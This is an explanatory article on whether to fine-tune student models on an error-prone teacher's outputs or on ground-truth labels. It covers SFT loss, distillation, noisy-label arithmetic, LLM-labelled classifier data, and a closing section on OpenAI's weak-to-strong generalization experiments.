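# Teacher-generated training targets versus ground truth when the teacher is often wrong

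## Training targets, teachers and ground truth

Fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to a task by training it further on examples that each pair a question with a text the model should learn to produce. Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions with reference answers, and a second model that answers 55% of them correctly. The developer must decide which texts to train the first model on.

The reference answers are all or nearly all right, but each may be only a letter or a number. The second model will write a full worked answer to every question, but 450 of those answers will be wrong. The developer could keep only the 550 that agree with the references, but this would remove the questions that were hard for the second model. Or the developer could show a model each reference answer and ask it to explain the answer in its own words. Researchers have tried all of these options, and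 none has been consistently best.

The student is the model being trained. The teacher is the model that supplies its examples, and may be larger than the student, smaller, or a copy of it. A training target is the text, or the set of probabilities, that the student learns to reproduce for a given question. Ground truth, also called gold, is the set of curated answers that the developer takes as correct. Teacher accuracy is the share of the task's questions that the teacher answers correctly, measured against ground truth. Here it is 55%.

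### What the loss rewards

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the tokens in a fixed target text. For a question x and a target y, it minimises this quantity, the loss:

`loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_before_t)`

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the target's t-th token, given the question and all the earlier target tokens. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student already assigns it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the student assigns it 0.01.

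The formula does not depend on whether the target is correct. Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 6?" and each number is one token. The student gives 0.80 to the correct answer, 102, and 0.05 to 112. If the target is 102, the loss is 0.22. If the teacher mistakenly wrote 112, the loss is 3.0, and training lowers it by making 112 more likely, just as it would for a correct answer that started at the same probability.

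When the student already knows the answer, a wrong target also produces larger gradients than the correct one. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient on each token's raw score as the student's probability for that token minus the target's. The wrong target, 112, therefore pushes its own score up with a gradient of size 0.95 and pushes the score of 102 down with one of size 0.80. The correct target would have pushed the score of 102 up with a gradient of size only 0.20.

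Xie and colleagues describe standard SFT as assuming that every target token is the one ideal continuation. They also point out that probability alone cannot distinguish a bad label from knowledge the student lacks and training should supply, since either may have low probability. This ambiguity matters a great deal when the teacher is unreliable. The total harm from 450 wrong targets depends partly on their pattern, since scattered mistakes can cancel out, while a student can learn an error that the teacher repeats on a recognisable kind of question.

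### Hard and soft targets

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs or on its full probabilities. A hard target is a single chosen answer or token. A soft target gives a probability for each possible one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced these terms in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where they argued that a trained model's probabilities for wrong answers also carry information. For example, an image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but a far higher one than it gives "carrot", which reflects what it has learned about which things look alike. In their experiment with handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 test errors. When it was also trained to match a larger network's soft targets, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. Where correct labels were available,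 adding them to the training improved the student further.

Soft targets can help when the teacher is unreliable because they preserve its uncertainty. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.50 to the wrong answer, 112, and 0.45 to the correct answer, 102. A hard target contains only 112, while a soft target also includes the 0.45 for 102. Soft targets don't help in this way when the teacher is confidently wrong, because they then give the correct answer little probability.

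*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) describes two ways to distill a model that generates text, using machine translation as the test case. In word-level distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities at each position of a sentence. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher first translates the entire training set, and the student then trains on those translations instead of the original ones. This second step is ordinary SFT with the same loss and a different dataset, so teacher answers and gold answers can easily be swapped for each other.

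A student can be more accurate than its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled an image classifier into a network with the same architecture and found that the student could outperform its teacher, which was possible only because it copied the teacher imperfectly. With more distillation data, the student matched the teacher more closely but became less accurate. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, students that matched it more closely tended to be slightly more accurate.

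### Measuring distance between distributions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over possible tokens v, it is `KL(P‖Q) = Σ_v P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v))`, the average log ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by P. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and the order of P and Q matters. Forward KL puts the teacher first and penalises a student that gives little probability to tokens the teacher favours. Reverse KL puts the student first and penalises it for favouring tokens that are improbable under the teacher. SFT minimises forward KL, because its loss equals the forward KL plus a term that does not depend on the student (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025, *Retaining by Doing*). Researchers also use KL to measure how far training has moved a model from an earlier version of itself.

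Training is on-policy when the student trains on text it has just generated, and off-policy when the text comes from any other source. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess. The grandmaster's moves are superb, but a novice rarely reaches the same positions. Similarly, a student that makes an early mistake its teacher never makes soon faces contexts its training texts did not cover, and its errors compound. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token.

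Text that the student wrote a while ago does not count as on-policy. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers sampled once from the initial model still caused considerable forgetting, meaning a loss of abilities the model had before. Drawing fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own unedited samples, the model's instruction-following scores dropped at any practical learning rate (the size of each update).

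Distribution match, the more general notion, is how probable a target text is under the student before training. *MixSD* (2026) measures it by the average loss per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, and a lower value means a closer match. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the average uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens.

### Two arguments about what to train on

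One argument favours familiar targets. If the text is close to what the student would have written, the student has little to change, so it learns the task more easily and its other abilities suffer less. *MixSD* puts this as a hypothesis about single tokens: likely ones need minimal parameter change, while unlikely ones move the parameters in directions that disrupt earlier behaviour. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) places the damage more narrowly, in tokens where the model is confident of one continuation and the target demands another. (The 112 above is such a token.)

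Some of the support comes from measuring how far training moves a model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence between a model before and after training, measured only on the new task, predicted how much it forgot elsewhere. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% with language models. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar relationship when training one 3-billion-parameter model on 23 datasets of equal size. The further a dataset moved the model, the more the model's scores fell on five non-mathematical benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.85.

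The opposing argument is that the purpose of training on examples is to learn their content. A student learns little from text it would have written anyway, and if that text is wrong, it learns the errors. On this view, better examples are worth more than familiar ones when the teacher is often wrong.

How often the teacher is wrong matters. In *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (2024), the teacher failed on only 10% of the instructions, and training only on verified answers did not significantly improve results at equal dataset size, though the filter also left fewer distinct instructions. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that removing or replacing a teacher's wrong answers had minimal effect.

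Results can be worse when the teacher is wrong more often. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes a model trained on unverified advice written by Google's Gemini. An audit judged about 28–40% of the sampled answers factually wrong. The trained model's text became more like the training data, but a blind model judge preferred the untrained version 46% of the time and the trained version 18%. On policy-sensitive questions, the trained model made four verified factual errors and the untrained one made none. These counts are small, but the training data contained the same kinds of error.

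Koh and colleagues found advantages to both ground truth and teacher-generated targets. Their students had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and one of the teachers was a copy of the student that was given the reference answer. At this size, such a teacher produced targets that were only about 60% accurate. Its students averaged 44.1 on the new tasks, against 52.2 for students trained by SFT on the reference answers, but they retained their older abilities better by about one point. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the developer wants, but the loss on new tasks is much larger than the gain in retention.

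Researchers also disagree about how much familiar text protects older abilities. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied who wrote the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, and held the rest of the training fixed. The learning rate had the largest effect. Whoever had written the text, average scores on unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. With forward KL, the lower rate barely reduced performance on the target task. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a small learning rate reduced forgetting but left the student short of the same target accuracy. Their students were trained on single sampled texts, while those of Piskorz and colleagues were trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which may account for part of the disagreement.

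### Correct answers, correct reasoning and familiar text

Three properties of a target are easy to confuse: whether its final answer is right, whether its reasoning is right, and whether the text is familiar to the student. For example, one target for simplifying 16/64 might divide top and bottom by 16 and arrive at 1/4. Another might strike out the two sixes and also arrive at 1/4. An automatic check of the final answer would accept it, although the method fails on almost any other fraction. A third might divide correctly by 16 but miscopy the result as 1/5. The same check would reject it, although its reasoning trace (the written steps before the answer) is sound until the last line. Researchers usually compute teacher accuracy from the final answer alone.

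Familiarity depends on the student, so it cannot be judged by reading the text. The bad method will be the most familiar of the three to a student that habitually cancels digits.

Text from another model can also be unfamiliar to a student. Koh and colleagues had several models rewrite gold science answers and measured the average loss per token under small Qwen2.5 students. The loss was 0.995 (a perplexity of about 2.7) for rewrites by a larger Qwen2.5 model and 1.245 (about 3.5) for rewrites by Google's Gemma 4. Qwen3.5, a later Qwen generation, produced the least familiar text, at 1.440 (about 4.2). Averaged over three task domains, rewrites from the stronger outside models were hardly more familiar than the gold answers.

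A stronger teacher does not remove the problem. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that Qwen models lost mathematical ability after training on general chat answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both more capable than the students. Perplexity predicted the damage only weakly, and training on lists of numbers did much less harm than training on chat text, even though the lists had higher perplexity. The proposed explanation is that students adopt a style of reasoning they use badly. A small amount of training on the student's own earlier answers restored most of the lost performance, which supports this explanation. If that is right, perplexity only roughly measures the kind of familiarity that matters for reasoning.

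Ground truth also has weaknesses. A reference that is just "1/4" contains no reasoning, so it trains the student to answer without any working. References can also be wrong, or be only one of many acceptable versions. Kim and Rush treated each gold translation as a noisy copy of an unobserved true sentence, and one of their methods trained the student on the teacher's candidate translation closest to the gold one.

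The gold text is sometimes written by a model. Chen and colleagues used answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as ground truth after filtering them for correctness, and Koh and colleagues used chemistry demonstrations written by GPT-4o as gold. Comparing "gold" and "teacher" targets can therefore mean comparing two models' outputs, one set of which has been checked.

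## Labels from a fallible model in classification

Yes/no labels are the simplest case for comparing a teacher with ground truth. In spam detection, for example, the target is one word. It contains no reasoning to copy and almost no style that could be unfamiliar to the student, so the comparison depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

### Random mistakes

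Suppose the teacher flips the true label with probability η, whatever the input. A student with true accuracy a then agrees with the teacher in two situations: both are right, with probability a(1 − η), or both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)η. (When there are only two answers, two wrong answers must match.) The total is:

`agreement = η + (1 − 2η)a`

*K2P* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to analyse prompts chosen by agreement with a teacher, and cites work on noisy labels going back to 1988. With a 70%-accurate teacher, η is 0.3. A perfect student agrees with 70% of the labels, a 90%-accurate student with 66%, and a guessing student with 50%. Agreement rises with accuracy whenever η is below one half, so given enough labels, the student that best matches the teacher is still the most accurate one.

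The number of labels needed can be large, though, because the formula multiplies every difference in accuracy by 1 − 2η. Suppose two students disagree on 10% of inputs, and the better one is right on 60% of those. Its true lead is 2 percentage points. With gold labels, this lead reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for distinguishing it from chance, after about 1,000 labels. With labels from the 70%-accurate teacher, the measured lead is only 0.8 points. The standard error for a given number of labels barely changes, because exactly one of the two students still matches the label on every disputed input. Since the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, detecting a lead 2.5 times smaller requires 6.25 times as many labels, or about 6,250.

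In general, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)². One gold label is worth about 1.6 labels from a 90%-accurate teacher, 6 from a 70%-accurate teacher and 25 from a 60%-accurate one. At 55%, the accuracy in the previous section's opening example, it is worth 100.

The same rate appears in a result about training. Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2023) prove in *SLaM* that a linear classifier can learn the true rule from noisy teacher labels, using a loss that accounts for the noise. Their bound on the number of training steps grows as 1/β², where β is how far the teacher's accuracy stays from 50%. This is an upper bound for a simple model, so the rate is a rough guide to how quickly labels become less useful as the teacher's accuracy approaches 50%.

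### Mistakes that repeat

All of this assumes the teacher is equally likely to be wrong on every input. If it isn't, its overall accuracy is a poor predictor of what a student will learn.

If a teacher sorts emails into ten categories and is right only 40% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other nine, each wrong category receives about 6.7% of the labels. The correct category is still six times as common as any other for every kind of email, so a student that learns the most common label for each kind will be right. The student can therefore become more accurate than the teacher, though it needs more examples than it would with gold labels.

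If refund requests are a tenth of the mail, a teacher that files them all under "complaints" but labels everything else correctly is right 90% of the time. Refund requests are easy to recognise, so the student learns this error along with the correct labels. A student that fits the teacher perfectly is also 90% accurate, and a million more labels from the same teacher would not raise its accuracy.

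Most real teachers fall between these two. Kontonis and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An image classifier trained on a tenth of the data ranked the correct class first about 53% of the time and in its top ten about 84% of the time. Its mistakes therefore mostly fell among a handful of plausible classes, rather than being arbitrary or identical.

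Whether a mistake is learnable also depends on the student. A student that cannot tell refund requests from other complaints has no way to copy the rule exactly, which makes a capable student more exposed to some errors than a weak one. (This becomes a central problem when the student is stronger than its teacher.)

Zhang and colleagues show that when a developer compares two candidates by their agreement with a teacher, the teacher's errors can distort the comparison only on inputs where the candidates give different answers. The distortion is at most twice the share of inputs on which the candidates differ and the teacher is wrong. A 60%-accurate teacher can therefore rank two candidates more reliably than a 90%-accurate one if fewer of its errors fall on inputs where the candidates differ.

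### Where gold labels overtake

Suppose a student trained on n gold labels has an excess error of 20/n, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible student, and a student trained on m teacher labels has an excess error of 0.06 + 20/m. Both the 20 and the 0.06 are invented for illustration. The 0.06 comes from the teacher's repeated mistakes, and adding more teacher labels does not reduce it.

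With 20,000 teacher labels, the excess error is 0.06 + 0.001, or 0.061. Gold labels give the same excess error when 20/n = 0.061, or n ≈ 328. With more than about 330 gold labels, the gold dataset gives lower excess error despite being much smaller. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the number of teacher labels and the floor.

| Teacher labels | Break-even gold labels, floor of 0.06 | Break-even gold labels, floor of 0.01 |
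|---|---|---|
| 200 | 125 | 182 |
| 2,000 | 286 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 328 | 1,818 |
| Unlimited | 333 | 2,000 |

With the higher floor, going from 20,000 teacher labels to an unlimited supply is worth five gold labels, while cutting the floor to 0.01 is worth about 1,500. Random mistakes matter much less at this scale. If the teacher also flipped 30% of yes/no labels at random, its 20/m term would become 125/m by the exchange rate above, but with 20,000 labels the break-even point would only fall from 328 to about 300.

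So when a developer has plenty of unlabelled data, the mistakes the teacher repeats matter more than how often it is wrong. Real learning curves are less regular than 20/n, but experiments with language models as labellers show some of the same behaviour.

### Language models against human labellers

Developers often use a large language model to label training data for a small, cheap classifier. Several comparisons with human labels give some idea of how many model labels it takes in practice to match the value of one human label.

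The clearest case for human labels comes from *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), which compared human and model labels for training four small language models. With 1,497 labels from each source, the students trained on human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher on F1 (a score that combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of relevant items found). With 11,451 model labels, 7.6 times as many, the gap narrowed to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. If the yes/no formula applied here, that increase would fully offset the errors of a teacher that was only 68% accurate. The remaining gap suggests that the teacher repeats some of its mistakes, although a teacher less accurate than that would also explain it. All the model labelling cost less than 70 cents, so human labels are worth buying only if the gain in F1 justifies the extra expense.

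*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained four small models to detect hate speech on TikTok, using labels from humans, a GPT model or a Qwen model. With 3,800 labels from each source, the GPT labels matched or slightly beat the human ones, while the Qwen labels did slightly worse. A larger set of 24,774 GPT labels cost a tenth as much as the 3,800 human labels and gave better results on three of the four models. The human labels still gave better results on the fourth.

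A third approach is to keep only labels on which several models agree. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) tried this on a task that matches text to international accounting rules. Training on 4,930 pairs that three language models had labelled unanimously gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on 1,616 human-labelled pairs. Training on human labels gave higher scores on rules that had appeared in training, and training on model labels gave higher scores on rules that had not, but the test included only 25 new rules, so the second difference could easily be due to chance. Requiring unanimity should remove many random mistakes, since three models rarely make the same one by chance, but it doesn't remove mistakes caused by a misconception that all three share.

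Model-generated labels can be better training targets than human labels when the human labels are inconsistent. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) studies the labelling of unhelpful patterns of thought, on which experts often disagree. In one configuration, a student trained on model-generated labels improved 33.1% over its baseline, while students trained on the human labels improved 16.1%. The paper attributes the difference to the model's labels being more consistent. That is plausible, but consistent labels are also easier to predict, even when they are consistently wrong.

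### Students that outdid their labels

In several experiments, the student was more accurate than the model that labelled its data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 experiment in which several language models voted on 48,330 labels for biased news text. Classifiers trained only on those labels beat the models that produced them by 5 to 9% on a standard correlation score.

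Two earlier studies show how this happens because they measured the teacher's errors against gold labels. Their models are several generations old. The task was mostly parsing, or marking the grammatical structure of a sentence, where a teacher produces a whole structure and can get part of it right. *Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 30 worked examples and had it label thousands of sentences, then trained T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model, on those labels. The table gives F1 scores when 50 gold examples were available in total.

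| Task | GPT-3.5 teacher | Student on 50 gold examples | Student on teacher labels | Student after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing news text | 69.1 | 0 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
| Parsing biomedical text | 60.0 | 0 | 63.8 | 67.5 |
| Tagging airline queries | 84.6 | 34.1 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| Tagging assistant commands | 87.9 | 30.6 | 89.3 | 91.4 |

The student beat its teacher on all four tasks. Fifty gold examples alone were far too few to train the student, which could not learn to produce a well-formed answer on parsing.

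The last column comes from repeated relabelling. Two students each train on a different half of the teacher's labels, then label the other half. New students train on those labels, and the process repeats. The halves have to be separate because a student reproduces its own training labels almost exactly, including the mistakes, so relabelling its own half would change very little.

These results also give a measured break-even point. On news text, three rounds with 20,000 unlabelled sentences did about as well as ordinary training on 500 gold ones. On the two tagging tasks, ordinary training still did worse even with 750 gold examples. The news figure of 500 is only coincidentally close to the toy calculation's 330.

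The teacher's mistakes did so little damage because the student fitted them without learning a rule for making them, which is close to the random case. Zhao and colleagues picked 100 sentences that the teacher had labelled almost perfectly (96.3 F1 against gold) and 100 that it had labelled badly (31.8 F1). The original student had learned both sets. When the researchers trained a new student without these 200 sentences, it agreed closely with the teacher on the well-labelled ones and poorly on the badly labelled ones. The good labels followed a general pattern that the student could learn from the rest of the data, but it had to memorise the bad ones one at a time.

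When the first student was trained on only 2,000 teacher labels, it produced poor labels, and doubling their number from 4,000 to 8,000 lowered the next student's score from 71.3 to 69.0.

In *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023), Zhao found that students fit the cleaner labels first. Partway through training, a student's own answer to a training sentence was often better than the label it was about to learn. This suggests that bad labels can be found without any gold ones, by looking for those the student is slow to fit. On biomedical text, the teacher, OpenAI's Codex, scored 62.3, and a student trained on all of its labels scored 65.6. A student trained only on the labels that an earlier student had fitted best scored 68.2. Using a model trained on those labels to relabel the rest raised the score to 69.0.

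A mistake the teacher makes every time would pass the method's test, because such a mistake is as easy to fit as a correct answer.

Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, studied self-distillation in a mathematical model simple enough to solve. A linear classifier trains on yes/no labels, some of them randomly flipped, then relabels the same data and trains again. The gain came mainly from correcting flipped labels and was largest for medium-sized datasets, but too many rounds of relabelling made the classifier worse. Hard labels did about as well as soft ones, and when no labels were flipped, soft labels improved accuracy by less than 0.4%. This is some evidence against the view that a teacher's probabilities for wrong answers are the main source of its value, at least in a setting this simple.

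### A student that learned to say "no answer"

Zhou and Ai (2024) report the opposite outcome in *Teaching-Assistant-in-the-Loop* on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer choices. They cite a score of 34.25% for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to show how inaccurate a teacher can be. The teacher in their own experiments, GPT-3.5 with worked examples in its prompt, scored 52.55%.

The student, GPT-J-6B, scored 21.3% before training, about what guessing would give. After training on the teacher's solutions to 2,000 problems, it scored 13.9%.

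The student scored below chance on the multiple-choice test because it learned from the teacher to write "no answer". The teacher often wrote this when its working led to a result that was not among the choices. "No answer" is always wrong, whereas scattered wrong choices would have left the student at about 20% at worst.

Removing those outputs from the training data brought the student back to 22.6%. Zhou and Ai also tried a broader filter, in which a third model, Vicuna-13B, judged whether each teacher solution looked right. This filter raised the share of correct solutions from 52.6% to 75.6% and the student's score to 25.5%. The test had 254 questions, so the difference between the two filters is about seven questions, and most of the recovery seems to come from removing one recognisable mistake.

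Teacher accuracy did not predict whether the labels would help. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the same teacher was right only 27.5% of the time, less often than on the task where its labels hurt the student. Yet training on all of its HotpotQA answers raised the student's score from 5.2% to 13.1%.

The benefit of filtering also varied by task. It added about three points on HotpotQA and almost nothing on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a common-sense quiz where the teacher scored 75%, it lowered the student's score by about a point. Filtering shrinks the training set, which can outweigh the gain in quality when the teacher is fairly accurate.

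### Correcting for the teacher's mistakes

A developer can adjust the training instead of discarding doubtful labels. The simplest adjustment is to give less weight to labels the teacher is unsure about. Kontonis and colleagues go further and build the teacher's error rate into the loss.

The method first estimates how likely the teacher is to be right on each input, using the teacher's margin, which is the gap between its two highest probabilities. The teacher is more often right when this margin is wide. The method measures how accuracy varies with margin on a small gold set, often 500 examples, that the teacher has not seen.

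During training, the method then compares the teacher's label with the label this teacher would probably give if the student's prediction were correct. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time on inputs like this one, and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The teacher should then output "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. This calculation applies the agreement formula to a single input. The loss compares 0.66 with the teacher's label. This limits the penalty when the teacher's label contradicts a confident prediction by the student, so training pushes the student less towards copying the teacher's mistakes. With many classes, the method assumes that a wrong label falls at random among the teacher's top few choices.

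The gains from correction were large when the teacher was poor. With gold labels for 5% of ImageNet, the teacher scored 39.5%. An ordinary student, trained on both the gold and teacher labels, scored 41.7%, and the corrected student scored 48.1%. With gold labels for 30% of the images, the teacher scored 67.9% and both students scored 69.1%.

Other methods did less well at the 5% level. Reweighting the teacher's labels gave 41.7%, no better than ordinary training, though it helped somewhat on smaller image datasets. Training the student to imitate the teacher's internal representations as well as its outputs gave 40.1%, below ordinary training. On a male/female photograph task with very few gold labels, a loss designed for random label noise narrowly beat the correction method.

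The correction uses the teacher's margin as a sign of its accuracy, so it can miss errors made with full confidence, like those of the refund-request teacher. It will treat that teacher's confident "complaint" labels as correct unless the small gold set happens to show that they are often wrong.

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, reach a related conclusion for simple statistical models. A student trained only on a teacher's predictions may beat the teacher or do much worse, and more unlabelled data does not always help. They propose using a weighted combination of the two models' predictions:

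`prediction = (1 − ξ) × teacher + ξ × student`

For ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line to many variables, the best value of ξ almost always gives a combination of teacher and student that is more accurate than the teacher. That value can be negative, in which case the combination moves away from the student. A small gold set is enough to determine ξ, but the teacher's predictions and unlabelled data are not, however much data there is. Unlabelled data therefore doesn't seem able to replace an independent check on the teacher.

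### Spending the gold labels on the teacher

One option is to train the teacher on the gold labels. A few hundred may be too few to train the student well but enough to correct a large model's systematic errors on the task. The corrected teacher can then label the remaining examples. In the toy calculation, this corresponds to using the gold labels to lower the floor.

*Text Data Augmentation in Low-Resource Settings via Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Kaddour and Liu, 2023) trains small students on labels from a 20-billion-parameter teacher. On the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, a student trained on 125 gold examples scored 60.7%. When Kaddour and Liu first fine-tuned the teacher on the same 125 examples and had it label about 2,000 more, the student scored 83.2%. A student trained on all 2,500 gold examples scored 86.6%, so 5% of the gold labels plus the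 teacher's labels gave most of the improvement. When the teacher invented new examples as well as labeling them, the student scored only 66.8%. The main comparison does not include labels from a teacher that wasn't fine-tuned, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning the teacher.

*Adapt, Label, Distill* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) does separate them. The task was object detection, in which a model finds objects in a picture and names them. The teacher was SAM 3, a large general-purpose vision model, and the students were small detectors that can run in real time. About 5% of the training images had gold labels. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector puts the right names on the right regions.

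In a test on images of waste for sorting, only 5% of the images had gold labels. A small detector trained on its own labels for the other 95% scored 37.9. With labels from SAM 3, which had not been trained on the 5%, the detector scored 32.7. When the researchers first trained SAM 3 on the 5%, its labels raised the detector's score to 48.9. The same detector scored 53.0 when trained on gold labels for every image.

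Two refinements for uncertain labels added another 1.6 points. The first weights each label by the teacher's confidence. The second keeps doubtful labels but gives them no weight, so the student learns nothing from those regions. This avoids a problem particular to detection, where deleting a doubtful label teaches the student that the region is empty, which is a new mistake if it contains an object.

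The approach did not work everywhere. The table gives scores in all six domains for the largest of their three students.

| Domain | Teacher after training on 5% gold | Student on 5% gold only | Student on gold and teacher labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish sorting | 58.8 | 30.8 | 51.6 |
| Industrial fruit images | 64.0 | 60.4 | 68.1 |
| Floating waste | 41.1 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| Aerial photographs | 27.1 | 12.5 | 18.5 |
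| Pigs | 60.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| X-rays | 67.5 | 73.0 | 69.8 |

In the first four domains, the teacher was more accurate than a student trained on the gold labels alone, and its labels raised the student's score by between 3.6 and 20.8 points. On pigs the two were about equal, and the gain was less than a point. On X-rays the teacher was worse than the student, and its labels lowered the student's score by 3.2 points. The X-ray teacher's own score had risen from 0.1 to 67.5, so a large improvement in the teacher does not guarantee that its labels will help. Before labelling the rest of the data, a developer could instead compare the trained teacher with a gold-only student on held-out gold examples. This check takes little work, though six domains are too few to establish that it is reliable in general.

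Gold labels can also help a developer choose a teacher. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (August 2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues wanted a small model that sorts harmful prompts into seven categories on an ordinary processor. They tested candidate teachers on gold data and chose Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, which had the highest average F1 across the categories, although its score of 0.517 is low for a teacher. Llama Guard labelled roughly 97,000 prompts.

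The researchers found two kinds of prompt on which this teacher was repeatedly wrong. It often missed personal information, so they added the correct category to 1,711 prompts built to contain it. It also labeled some prompts safe in two collections that contained only harmful ones. For those prompts, they consulted a second model and then the original dataset's category, and dropped 90 that neither resolved.

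In a test on one small network, these corrections made no clear difference. Without them, one score was 0.021 higher and another was 0.013 lower, which is within the noise of a single run. The corrections changed under 3% of the training data, so a large effect was unlikely. Giving more weight to rare categories had a much larger effect. Without it, average F1 on the main test fell from 0.422 to 0.251.

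The trained students performed almost as well as their teacher and shared its weaknesses. On the main test, the teacher scored 0.556 and a student with a sixteenth of its parameters scored 0.503. The student wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with the teacher's 4.8%, but missed 29% of harmful ones, compared with the teacher's 26%. Both were weak on illicit acts and harmful advice. The researchers suspect that the category definitions are the cause, since models of very different sizes failed on the same categories, but most of those models had also been trained on this teacher's labels.

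They could see these weaknesses because no teacher had labelled any of the 6,361 gold examples. If Llama Guard had also labelled the test set, a student that copied its mistakes would have been marked correct for them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows that this effect can be large even between different models. Labels from Meta's Llama scored significantly higher against GPT-4's labels than against human labels. Even after people reviewed a model's suggested labels, using those labels as ground truth still inflated the model's measured performance.

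## Weak models supervising stronger ones

Most of the corrections and checks in the previous section depend on a small set of gold labels, which may not exist once a model is better at a task than the people supervising it. For example, if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, no reviewer can reliably tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted. Developers could still train on the reviewers' verdicts, but the reviewers would be the inaccurate teacher, with no ground truth to check them against.

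Developers already train assistants on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare an assistant's responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This works well as long as people can tell good responses from bad ones.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied what might happen when people can't reliably supervise a model, using a small model in place of the human supervisors. They hoped that a strong model would already have most of the relevant abilities from pretraining, so that the small model's labels would only need to bring them out.

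### Three training runs and one score

The experiment has three training runs:

1. Fine-tune a small model on gold labels. This is the weak supervisor, which then labels new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, estimates what the student could have achieved with ground truth.

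The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

`PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)`

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. Training on gold labels would have given the student another 15 right answers in every 100. A PGR of 0 means the student scores the same as its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it scores lower. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the remaining gap is. Scores of 88%, 89% and 90% also give a PGR of 0.5, but gold labels would then add only one percentage point.

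Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely.

The best results came from 22 language datasets that the team had turned into yes/no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Even with very weak supervisors, large students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest often recovered more than half.

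In chess, the task was to find the best first move in a puzzle. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For each supervisor, PGR was lower with larger students.

On reward modelling, where students had to predict which ChatGPT responses people preferred, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging because reward modelling is the step of RLHF that weak human supervision would directly affect.

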